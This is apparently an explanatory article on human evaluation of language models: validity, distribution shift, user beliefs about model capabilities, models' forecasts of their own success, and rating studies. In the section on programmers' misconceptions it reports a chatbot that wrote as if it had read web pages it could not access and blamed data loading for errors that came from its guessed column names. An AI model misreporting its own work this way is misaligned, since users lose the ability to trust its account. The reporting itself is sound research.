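# Human evaluation of language models: judging fit to a task and performance on unusual data

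## What human evaluation measures, and what task fit and distribution shift mean

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text one fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The two broad ways to assess a model are benchmarks and human evaluation. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and a computer can usually run it unattended. In human evaluation, people rate the model's outputs, grade its work or use it for a task.

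People usually evaluate a model to learn how it will perform on work outside the evaluation. Suppose a hospital asks ten doctors to grade two hundred discharge letters that a model wrote. The hospital wants to know how good next year's letters will be, when the patients are different and a tired junior doctor is typing the request. The grades help with that only if they capture what makes a discharge letter good and if next year's cases resemble the two hundred, and either condition can fail without anyone noticing.

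### Forms of human evaluation

Researchers in natural language generation, the field that develops programs that write, were slow to adopt experiments. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, reports that none of the 25 papers at the field's 1990 conference included a structured test of a quantitative hypothesis. By 2010, researchers who had people evaluate generated text mostly asked them to rate it on a scale or rank several versions. Researchers now use a wider range of methods to answer different questions.

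| Form | What people do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Score an output on a scale, say 1 to 5 for clarity | How good does this look to this reader? |
| Pairwise comparison | Pick the better of two outputs | Which model do these readers prefer? |
| Error annotation | Mark each mistake or omission in a text | What is wrong with it, and how often? |
| Graded work | Mark a finished piece of work by professional standards | Would this pass in the trade? |
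| Task use | Do a task with the model, often against a group without it | Do people do better with it? |
| Effect in real life | Go about their business while researchers track an outcome | Does anything that matters change? |

Methods lower in the table tend to cost more and to come closer to measuring what the person who commissioned the study wanted to know. Ratings are cheap, but Reiter argues that they suit current models less well than they suited older, clumsier ones. Nearly everything a current model writes is fluent, so readability scores differ little, and crowdworkers (people who do small online jobs for pay) may have a chatbot do the rating. Researchers increasingly ask knowledgeable people to mark specific faults instead. Pairwise comparison ranks models without showing how good any of them is, so a model can win every comparison even if all its answers are wrong.

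Experts matter because a text can be readable and accurate and still be the wrong thing to say. In *Challenges in Evaluating LLMs*, Reiter (2024) describes showing a doctor a health-related output from a Google paper, presumably included there as a good example. The doctor was horrified and said she would never say this to a patient. This is one anecdote, but ratings of fluency and accuracy alone would not have captured her objection.

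Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. Reiter considers a medical model unacceptable if it gives good output 99.9% of the time and harmful output the other 0.1%. If one in a thousand of the hospital's letters is harmful, a random sample of 200 has about an 82% chance of containing no harmful letters.

Studies of real-life effect track an indicator that someone already cares about, using randomised trials, before-and-after comparisons or observation. Reiter finds very few of them in the research literature and partly blames a culture that rewards publishing many papers quickly. The omission matters because models that handle written health scenarios well do much worse when members of the public ask the questions.

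### Task fit and the socio-technical gap

Task fit is how well a model serves particular users doing a particular task under the conditions of use. Because it depends on more than the model, a model that suits a lawyer who checks every citation may be unsuitable for a tenant who won't check them.

Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, argue that evaluators should provide a valid assessment of whether, and how far, a model meets human needs in a particular use. They take the phrase "socio-technical gap" from Mark Ackerman, who in 2000 described an inevitable divide between people's needs in a given setting, which are flexible and nuanced, and what software can do, which is rigid. Such an assessment matters more for general-purpose models because the same model is built into search tools, writing aids and many other products, and a product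 manager who adopts it has to know whether it will serve her users.

They judge methods by two kinds of realism. Context realism is how closely the test resembles the way people will use the technology. Human requirement realism is how closely the measure tracks what those people require of it. Their running example is an app that summarises old emails and chats so that the user can write the next message. Its users need a summary that covers the important points, is easy to understand and helps them act.

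A standard summarisation benchmark compares the model's text with a reference, which may be the preview sentence a journalist wrote for a news story. This comparison is poor on both counts. Human ratings of fluency and consistency come closer to what users require, but a rater who doesn't know why the user wants the summary cannot judge whether it helps. Describing the situation to the raters first is a fairly cheap fix. Studying real users doing their real tasks is the most realistic and most expensive option, and field studies are both more realistic and more expensive than laboratory studies. Liao and Xiao also think simulated users can be useful, provided developers check the simulation against data from real users.

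Nobody can run a field study for every use of a general-purpose model, so one alternative is to measure general abilities, as IQ and school tests do, and let adopters work out the rest. Liao and Xiao consider a version of this. They reply that tests of people rest on a long line of research into whether scores predict later success, and that critics still fault those tests for misjudging people with less typical histories. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out a general test that someone has checked against success in use. Settling the disagreement would take evidence about how well such tests predict success, and theirs is a position paper with no experiments. Its most usable advice is to study a use realistically first, then design ratings and automatic scores for that use and validate them against the realistic study.

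### Construct validity

The journalist's preview sentence is a poor standard for judging a chat summary because comparing against it measures something else. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the ability its makers say it captures. The idea comes from psychological testing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws on Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that the problem arises whenever a test stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. Unlike length, "reasoning" and "helpfulness" have no agreed unit. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, because that decides whether it can file their taxes, and do not really care how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark.

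*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of how much care benchmark makers take over this. It began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then screened them down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. The reviewers then coded each article for what it set out to measure, the tasks and scoring rule it used, and the claims it made at the end.

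Most articles (78.2%) defined what they measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks that their makers had constructed. Most (81.3%) used exact matching against a stored answer for at least some of their scoring, while 13.0% used human ratings, including 1.8% that used nothing else. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

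These counts cover only what authors reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its authors never argued that it was. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review. One primary reviewer coded each article, and when two people coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged a middling 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement matters more for judgement calls, such as whether a definition is contested, than for whether a benchmark used exact matching.

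Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, most of them about defining what is being measured, sampling items properly and analysing errors. They consider GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic problems, a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. The difficulty comes when someone reads the score as a measure of "logical reasoning".

Researchers can also test construct validity by comparing benchmark scores. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models similarly, and should agree with each other more than with benchmarks that measure something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed as strongly as those with the same label. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, which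 may mean that their makers understood the label differently. Model rankings on one widely reported test of social bias were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks that need human scoring, but human scoring does not prevent the problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or length. A trial may then record higher essay scores even though the participants have not become better writers.

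### External validity and distribution shift

Even if the hospital's doctors grade exactly the right qualities, the result may not hold for next year's letters. External validity is whether a study's result holds for other people, tasks and settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists the usual threats to it (convenient samples of participants, short artificial tasks, a model that changes after the study) and advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration.

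That advice fits a view that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes, in which validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test. Validity can therefore be judged only after someone states what they intend to infer from the score. The same two hundred grades may support "this model writes acceptable letters for routine knee operations here" but not "this model writes acceptable discharge letters".

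To state it properly one needs a target distribution: the mix of inputs, users and conditions that the model will meet in the use one cares about. Distribution shift is a difference between that mix and the data behind the model's training or evaluation. Write $P(x)$ for how often an input of type $x$ turns up, and $s(x)$ for the model's chance of success on it. The overall success rate is then

$$S = \sum_x P(x)\,s(x).$$

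$S$ can change in two ways. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs $P(x)$ changes while $s(x)$ stays the same. In concept shift, $s(x)$ itself changes. The input looks the same, but the right answer or the chance of success is different, as when a new tax year changes the answer to an old question. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions for training and test data, which use the correct label instead of success. Its example of covariate shift is a classifier that learned to recognize dogs from photographs taken on grass and is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, for which the correct label is still "dog".

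A small calculation shows how much the mix alone can do. Say a model is right on 95% of common cases and 60% of rare ones. If an evaluation contains 90% common cases and 10% rare ones, the model scores

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%.

If the people who then use it bring 40% common cases and 60% rare ones, it scores

0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74%.

The model has not changed. An evaluator who knows the new mix can predict the drop by reweighting the old results, but this requires separate results for the two kinds of case, not just the overall 91.5%.

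The cause of the drop can't be identified from the lower figure alone. Overall success would also fall to 74% if the mix stayed at 90/10 but success on common cases fell from 95% to about 75.6%. That would be a concept shift, and no reweighting of the old results would have predicted it.

The mix of common and rare cases can also determine which model is better. A rival that is right on 88% of common cases and 80% of rare ones would score lower than the first model on the original evaluation (87.2% to 91.5%) but higher in use (83.2% to 74%). The rival scores higher whenever common cases make up less than about 74% of the total, so we can't say which model is better here without specifying a target distribution.

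For language models, more than the inputs can shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts the scoring rule as part of the evaluation distribution, and notes that the prompt style, the tools or the safety policy may change between training and use. A rubric that rewards thoroughness can give a high score to an output that is too long for a user who wants two lines.

### Unusual compared with what?

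An out-of-distribution input is rare or absent in some reference distribution, which the example didn't specify when it called some cases "rare". For a language model, there are at least three possible reference distributions. Pretraining data is the huge body of text from which the model learns its general abilities. Fine-tuning data is the smaller, more carefully chosen collection that developers then use to turn the model into an assistant. The evaluation set is the collection of inputs that researchers used to test the model. A question full of spelling mistakes, for example, may be absent from a set of exam questions but common on the web.

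To be sure that a test input is out of distribution, researchers sometimes train a model themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained one from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of GPT-4-written stories that should contain no typos, and then added typos to the test inputs, which made them out of distribution for that model. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that handle images as well as text, examined existing models instead. It compared its unusual images with the training collections of open models and estimated, with 95% confidence, that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of such models. For closed models, it had to rely on comparison with a conventional test set.

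Most leading models are closed, and their developers disclose little about training data. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found an average of about 40, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its evaluations. Freely downloadable models are often little better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

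New disclosure laws have been of limited help. California has required a "high-level summary" of training data since January 2026, and Orr (2026) notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that OpenAI's summary names broad categories such as public internet sources, licensed datasets and user data. The European Union requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" that follows a template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents as a minimal baseline. Enforcement began in August 2026.

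*GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, has found 80 such summaries and lists 46 models that appear to lack one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earns a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. A few smaller projects, such as the Swiss public model Apertus, earn As, so fuller disclosure is possible. When enforcement began, the same group reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the websites it crawls, and that most cite Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version.

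A researcher outside these companies therefore cannot look up whether a type of question was rare in a leading model's training data, but can usually measure distance from the study's own evaluation set. If the model does worse on items that are rare in that set, they may also have been rare in its training data, or they may be harder. If it does just as well, the test may resemble the pretraining data, which is how *From Approximation to Emergence* explains some apparent robustness.

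## Surveys of how people judge what a model can do

The calculations so far took the target distribution as given. Users of a general-purpose chatbot determine that distribution by choosing what to ask, partly by guessing what the model can handle. If they guess badly, they will give even a good model tasks it can't do. Researchers have therefore surveyed people's guesses and, more recently, tested whether people act on them.

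### When users choose the questions

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give a framework for this. Write $f(x)$ for a model's answer to question $x$, and let $t(x,f(x))$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When the question frequencies $p(x)$ are fixed, performance is the same kind of weighted sum as before:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,t(x,f(x)).$$

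When people choose the questions, the frequencies depend on the model, because people ask more of a model they trust. The fixed $p(x)$ gives way to $h(x|f)$, the human deployment distribution, which is the set of questions people choose to give model $f$ and how often they ask each. Performance becomes

$$\sum_x h(x|f)\,t(x,f(x)).$$

Suppose model A gets right every question that model B gets right, and perhaps others. A can never score below B on a fixed set of questions, but it can when people choose which questions to ask each model. If people ask A only a question it gets wrong and B only a question it gets right, A scores 0 and B scores 1. Such a reversal is possible whenever A makes some mistakes and B gets something right. But the proof lets people choose questions in any way, so it doesn't show how often reversals happen.

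Vafa and colleagues also give a more natural example. Model 1 can do only arithmetic. Model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. If a fixed test had 100 questions on each of the three subjects, model 1 would get 100 of the 300 right (33%) and model 2 would get 200 right (67%).

A user now chooses which questions to give each model. She correctly works out that model 1 can only do arithmetic, so she gives it the 100 arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. She sees model 2 solve some calculus and concludes that it can do all mathematics, so she gives it all 300 questions, and it answers 200 correctly. Her success rate is 100% with model 1 and 67% with model 2, although model 2 is at least as good on every question.

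Whether she is worse off with model 2 depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Model 2 gave her 100 extra right answers, along with 100 wrong ones. Suppose each error cancels out $c$ correct answers, and a question she never asks has a value of zero. Model 1 is then worth 100 to her and model 2 is worth $200-100c$, so model 2 is the better choice when $c$ is below 1. If she can spot a wrong answer at a glance, $c$ is close to zero and the lower success rate hardly matters. If the answers go straight into the design of a bridge, $c$ is very large and she should stick to model 1. In both cases her misjudgement of model 2 loses her the equivalent of $100c$ correct answers, because with an accurate picture of it she would have had the 200 right answers and no wrong ones.

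The same $c$ determines when to use a model at all. Giving a model a question is worthwhile if its chance of answering correctly is above $c/(1+c)$. This threshold is 50% when an error cancels one correct answer and 99% when it cancels 99. Model 2 answers half of the calculus questions correctly, so its advantage disappears at exactly $c=1$.

### The 2024 survey

Nobody can try a model on every question, so people extrapolate from the answers they have seen. Vafa and colleagues call this pattern the human generalization function. It describes a person's belief that a model will get question $x$ right after seeing how it answered another question $x'$.

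To measure it, they recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Respondents did this for 15 pairs of questions, which typically took 12 minutes and paid $2.50. The survey didn't name any model. Its 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks: 57 academic and professional subjects in the MMLU benchmark, and 22 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles chosen to be difficult for language models.

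In a pilot with random pairs, most people did not change their estimate. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, gives little evidence about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore used a bandit algorithm, which samples more from whatever has worked best so far while still trying other options. After each of seven stages, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from the tenth ranked most likely to do so. A final stage added 492 pairs for testing, each judged by at least eight people. The full dataset holds 18,972 judgements. Because the sampling favoured pairs that change minds, the share of changed beliefs in the data does not show how often people generalize in ordinary use.

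People's extrapolations were fairly predictable. Given one pair in which beliefs changed and one in which they did not, BERT would rank the two correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. People also changed their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. On random pairs, BERT estimated a 46% chance that beliefs would change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. These estimates are probably too high because of the pairs BERT was trained on, but the survey responses show the same asymmetry.

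Vafa and colleagues then asked how well such beliefs matched the actual performance of eight models. If $b$ is a person's belief that the model will be right, and $y$ is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, each judgement earns

$$yb + c\,(1-y)(1-b),$$

which rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, with $c$ again the cost of an error. Dividing the average by the highest possible average puts the score between 0 and 1. Three of the eight models show the pattern, with the size of the smallest in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model):

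| Model | $c=1$ (use above 50% confidence) | $c=9$ (90%) | $c=19$ (95%) | $c=99$ (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scores best of the eight models when errors and correct answers count equally, but worst when one error cancels 99 correct answers. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, leading them to use the models where the models fail. In one case, the larger Llama-2 model correctly tracked who was playing in which position after some swaps in a football match. People who saw this became more confident that it would answer a near-identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

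The table does show the reversal, but it is small and rather indirect. GPT-4 still leads at the 90% threshold. At 99%, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to the average doubt people felt about questions the model got wrong. Their average confidence on those questions was therefore a little over 60% for both Alpaca and GPT-4, and only one or two points higher for GPT-4. A user who insists on 99% confidence would rarely give the model a question when their confidence is near 60%, yet the score counts all of these questions. The beliefs are also BERT's estimates, computed for 500 sampled pairs, so no respondent saw GPT-4's record and then decided where to use it. The survey gives good evidence that people generalize in patterned ways that don't match how models fail, but much weaker evidence that better models do worse when people decide where to use them.

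In a smaller experiment, respondents saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Their predictions of success on further questions were better calibrated for people than for models. The patterns may therefore come from respondents judging models by rules that work on colleagues and classmates.

Nobody appears to have repeated the main survey with the models of 2026, though newer studies test parts of the argument. A repeat would need harder questions, because current models get most of MMLU right. Its respondents would also have had two more years of practice with chatbots, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalizations to change with experience.

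### Judging a model by human difficulty

A person who fails an easy question will probably fail a hard one. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) find that people expect the same of AI. In their laboratory experiments, participants treated a failure on a task that humans find easy, or a success on one that humans find hard, as highly informative about the AI's overall performance. This could lead them to make poor decisions about adopting it, because what is easy for a person may not be easy for a model. Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Some of its unhelpful answers resembled what a person might have said and others did not. Both kinds were equally uninformative about the AI's quality, but the less human-like answers reduced potential users' trust and future use more.

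A later experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), had 577 participants bid for the use of an AI after seeing it make errors. More errors lowered the bids, but errors on easy tasks did not lower them significantly more than errors on hard tasks, contrary to the preregistered hypothesis. This result and the earlier finding can both be right, because the earlier one concerns what people believe about accuracy and this one concerns what they will give up to use the tool. A difference too small to detect with 577 people could also exist.

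People also seem to project their own preferences onto models. In a laboratory experiment with GPT-4o, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people's predictions of the model's choices were closer to human choices than to the model's own. This error differs from misjudging difficulty, because a choice may have no right answer. Studies of prediction therefore have to make clear what participants are predicting. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tells participants to predict how a "robot" will answer a follow-up question, even if they think its answer will be wrong. They predict first without an explanation of the robot's reasoning and then with one.

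### From belief to delegation

The framework assumes that people give a model the questions they think it will get right. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 American adults on Prolific and a simulated AI whose answers the researchers had scripted. The AI was right 30% of the time at detecting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order. In every round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

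People were more likely to delegate if they thought the AI was more accurate, and less likely if they were more confident in their own ability, though the second effect was somewhat smaller. Beliefs about the AI therefore do predict delegation, at least when people make a one-off choice between accepting an answer and working alone. Much real use is less clear-cut, because people edit and question the AI's answers.

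Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. For example, suppose someone starts at 60% and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. If the next answer is wrong, the belief should fall by $0.6/11$, or about 5.5 percentage points. Half of that is about 2.7 points.

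Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. A participant who finished one task 10 points more optimistic than another participant began the next task about 3 points more optimistic. Once the analysis accounted for that belief, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task did not help predict the participant's starting belief on the next. Biswas and colleagues count any carryover as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict, since a single system performed all three tasks, and someone who has never seen it plan a trip could reasonably treat its performance on grammar as weak evidence of how well it would do. In this study that evidence was misleading, because the AI that was usually wrong about grammar was usually right about pictures.

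This experiment recorded choices as people made them, which matters because people describe their own habits poorly. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how often people said they would use AI on various tasks with how often participants actually did. Actual use was higher in all four categories, from looking up information to creating content, and the gap was clear even on easy tasks. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of participants did. More than a fifth used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday. A deployment distribution built from stated intentions would therefore contain too few easy questions, and would probably make the model look less successful in use than it is. Participants also overestimated how much they gained from using AI on simple tasks, and professional developers have misjudged its effect on their own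 speed.

Better beliefs would not fix everything. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who knows exactly how good the AI is. This is mathematics, with no participants, real or simulated. The worker succeeds 75% of the time alone and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. In the model's illustrative settings a success is worth 8 to the worker and a failure costs him 6. Suppose the effort of doing the task costs him another 3, and that he can't detect the AI's errors. Working alone is then worth

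0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 3 = 1.5,

while delegating is worth

0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1.

He delegates, and the value of his work to his employer falls from 6.6 to 4.9. The employer has more at stake in each success and failure and bears less of the effort. A colleague in the same position who is reasonably good at catching errors would delegate, check the output and succeed about 80% of the time, which leaves the employer better off than before. In this model, small differences in checking ability can change how workers choose to work. Bad delegation in the field therefore doesn't prove that users have misjudged the language model, since they may not bear the consequences of its errors.

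### Programmers' misconceptions

Participants in the delegation experiment always saw the correct answer, but people in ordinary use often don't, so their false beliefs can last. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for such beliefs in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and could only read and write text. It could not open web pages, run programs or remember earlier conversations, so a request that depended on these abilities suggests a misconception.

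The researchers took 11,429 English-language conversations containing Python code and used language models to flag those likely to contain misconceptions. Human annotators then checked the flagged conversations. Removing duplicates and conversations in other languages left 754, of which 450 contained at least one apparent misconception.

| What the user seemed to assume | Conversations |
|---|---|
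| The assistant can read web pages | 221 |
| It can calculate like a calculator or algebra program | 85 |
| It can run code | 84 |
| It can produce pictures, sound or video | 62 |
| It remembers earlier conversations | 8 |
| It can act on the user's own computer | 7 |
| It knows of events after its training ended | 6 |
| It obeys a command to clear the conversation | 5 |

A conversation can appear in more than one row. The 450 are about 4% of the conversations screened, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how common misconceptions are. The screening may have missed cases, and the researchers had already dropped types of misconception that people could not identify consistently. Some users may also have been testing the chatbot to see what would happen.

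The assistant's replies help to explain why users keep these beliefs. The assistant said it lacked some ability in only about a quarter of the conversations in which users assumed it had web access. In some others, it wrote as if it had read the page. One user gave it a link to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse it. The program referred to columns that did not exist, and when it crashed, the assistant told the user to check that the dataset had loaded correctly. That reply would have given the user little reason to suspect that the column names were guesses.

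Many chatbots can now search the web and run code, so these counts are out of date. It is still hard to know which abilities are switched on in a given product, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend that tools show users what they can do outside the conversation itself.

### Models' forecasts of their own success

If users can't tell where a model will succeed, the model's own forecasts might help. Those forecasts are calibrated if the model succeeds on about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance. Separately, they discriminate if successes get higher forecasts than failures. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Someone deciding which tasks to give the model mainly needs discrimination, because anyone with enough past results can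 correct forecasts that are uniformly too high.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. All the models were overconfident, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. More capable models did not generally forecast better, except among Anthropic's Claude models, where they were less overconfident and better at predicting which tasks they would solve.

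In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts. The model earned a dollar for completing a task and lost a dollar for failing, and the researchers chose the tasks so that it could do half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to decline about half the contracts. Its profits rose, mostly because it accepted less work, though it improved little at telling good contracts from bad. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and roughly broke even. The models' choices were approximately rational given their forecasts of success, so the losses came from forecasts that were too high.

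Longer tasks are closer to what people now delegate to models. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three frontier models of the time on 100 software repairs, most of which required changes to several files. A second copy of the same model reviewed each finished repair and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average forecast after the work | Actual success | AUROC before the work | AUROC after |
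|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Forecasts made before any work began distinguished successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished repair did, perhaps because a plausible-looking repair is reassuring. With 100 tasks the difference could be chance, but it is clear that seeing the work did not help much. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the forecasts for good and bad repairs about equally, and simple arithmetic on the original forecasts could have done better. For the other two models, it may also have helped distinguish good repairs from bad ones.

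Training can improve the forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at each step of a task, with a reward of $1-(c-Y)^2$. Here $c$ is the stated confidence (no longer the cost of an error), and $Y$ is 1 if the whole task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, stating 90% gives an average reward of 0.43, while stating 30% gives 0.79.

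On recorded attempts at three kinds of simulated task, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of that gain is less useful than it looks, since a predictor that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the outputs did as well or better on two of the three, presumably because long attempts tend to fail. When Hathidara had the model act live in one of the simulated environments, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and AUROC in the first few steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10. The model had mainly learned to recognize which tasks it would fail. It remained much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, but that skill is less useful to a user choosing what to delegate.

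## Rating studies in which people score or compare outputs

Neither users' guesses nor models' forecasts reliably predict where a model will succeed, so the obvious next step is to have people rate its outputs. Their ratings depend on which outputs they read, who they are and what they think they are judging, so every stage of a study's design can make the results less relevant to the intended use.

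### Steps in a rating study

In *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (Guo, Ji and colleagues, 2025), 82 current and former postgraduate students used four chatbots for research tasks. Each person picked a task in their own field, worked on it with a chatbot for up to 20 minutes, and scored the chatbot from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong) on nine qualities, such as accuracy of analysis and speed of response. They then did the same with the other chatbots. Across 604 sessions, Grok-3 averaged 4.30, Gemini 2.5 4.09, DeepSeek-R1 4.08 and OpenAI's o3-mini 3.91.

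Letting people type their own questions is more realistic than giving everyone the same list. But all the tasks involved reviewing literature or proposing new ideas, so a scientist who wants help with a grant application over several weeks learns little from the scores. The scores also depend on who the raters are. These raters could judge an answer in their own field, and most had used chatbots for months. A first-year student might prompt the same model badly and give full marks to a wrong answer.

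Raters also need to know what they are judging. Reiter's *Human eval* (2024) describes attempts to repeat older evaluations. In one, a system had defined the technical term "etchplain" as "see etchplain", and raters disagreed about whether that was fluent. In another, raters counted redundancies in short descriptions of pubs and got very different totals from the original study, partly because it was unclear how to count a repeated phrase. When instructions don't cover such cases, raters rely on their own idea of what the text is for, which may differ from the user's.

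Psychological effects matter when choosing a rating scale. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Amazon, sorts the problems of human evaluation under six headings: consistency, scoring criteria, differentiating (whether the test set can tell strong models from weak ones), user experience, responsibility and scalability. Under user experience, it cites a 2020 study of recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item when asked again a short time later. Ratings in the middle of a scale tend to be less stable than extreme ones. Some studies found that people are more consistent when they choose between two outputs, but researchers must then shuffle the order, because the output people see first can affect how they judge the other.

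A score may also measure something other than what it is meant to measure. In Guo's study, ratings of how much time and effort a model saved correlated strongly with ratings of how fast it replied, so people may have judged the savings partly by how fast the text appeared. Elangovan and colleagues describe a much older experiment in which people preferred a two-level computer menu, even though they worked faster and made fewer mistakes with a one-level menu.

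Researchers then check whether raters agree. A common statistic is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two doctors each reject 10 of the hospital's 200 discharge letters and give the same verdict on 184 of them, or 92%. Since each accepts 95% of the letters, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, and kappa is only 0.16. They both reject just two letters, and they disagree about the other 16 that either of them thought was bad. Reiter notes that raters often agree poorly when all the texts are very good. This arithmetic is part of the reason, because when nearly everything passes, the few doubtful cases determine kappa.

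When agreement is low, researchers are tempted to remove the raters who disagree. Guo and colleagues excluded raters whose scores for a model had a rank correlation below 0.4 with those of other raters. This removes people who click at random, but it can also remove people with unusual needs, and it makes the remaining raters look more consistent than the original group.

The last step is to combine the scores, usually by averaging. Grok-3 had the highest average in Guo's study, but Gemini 2.5 ranked first on the finance tasks and last on the education tasks. Guo and colleagues conclude that the discipline mostly changes the size of the gaps between models, not their order. The study had only about 19 sessions for each model in each discipline, so chance could explain much of the difference in Gemini's rank. Even so, the overall average is not a good reason for a finance department to choose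 Grok-3.

### Preference leaderboards and the Bradley-Terry model

The best-known rating study is Arena, a website that collects votes continuously. It began as a research project at Berkeley in 2023 and was previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Anyone can type a prompt and see answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one or declares a tie, and then learns the models' names. Votes on named models don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

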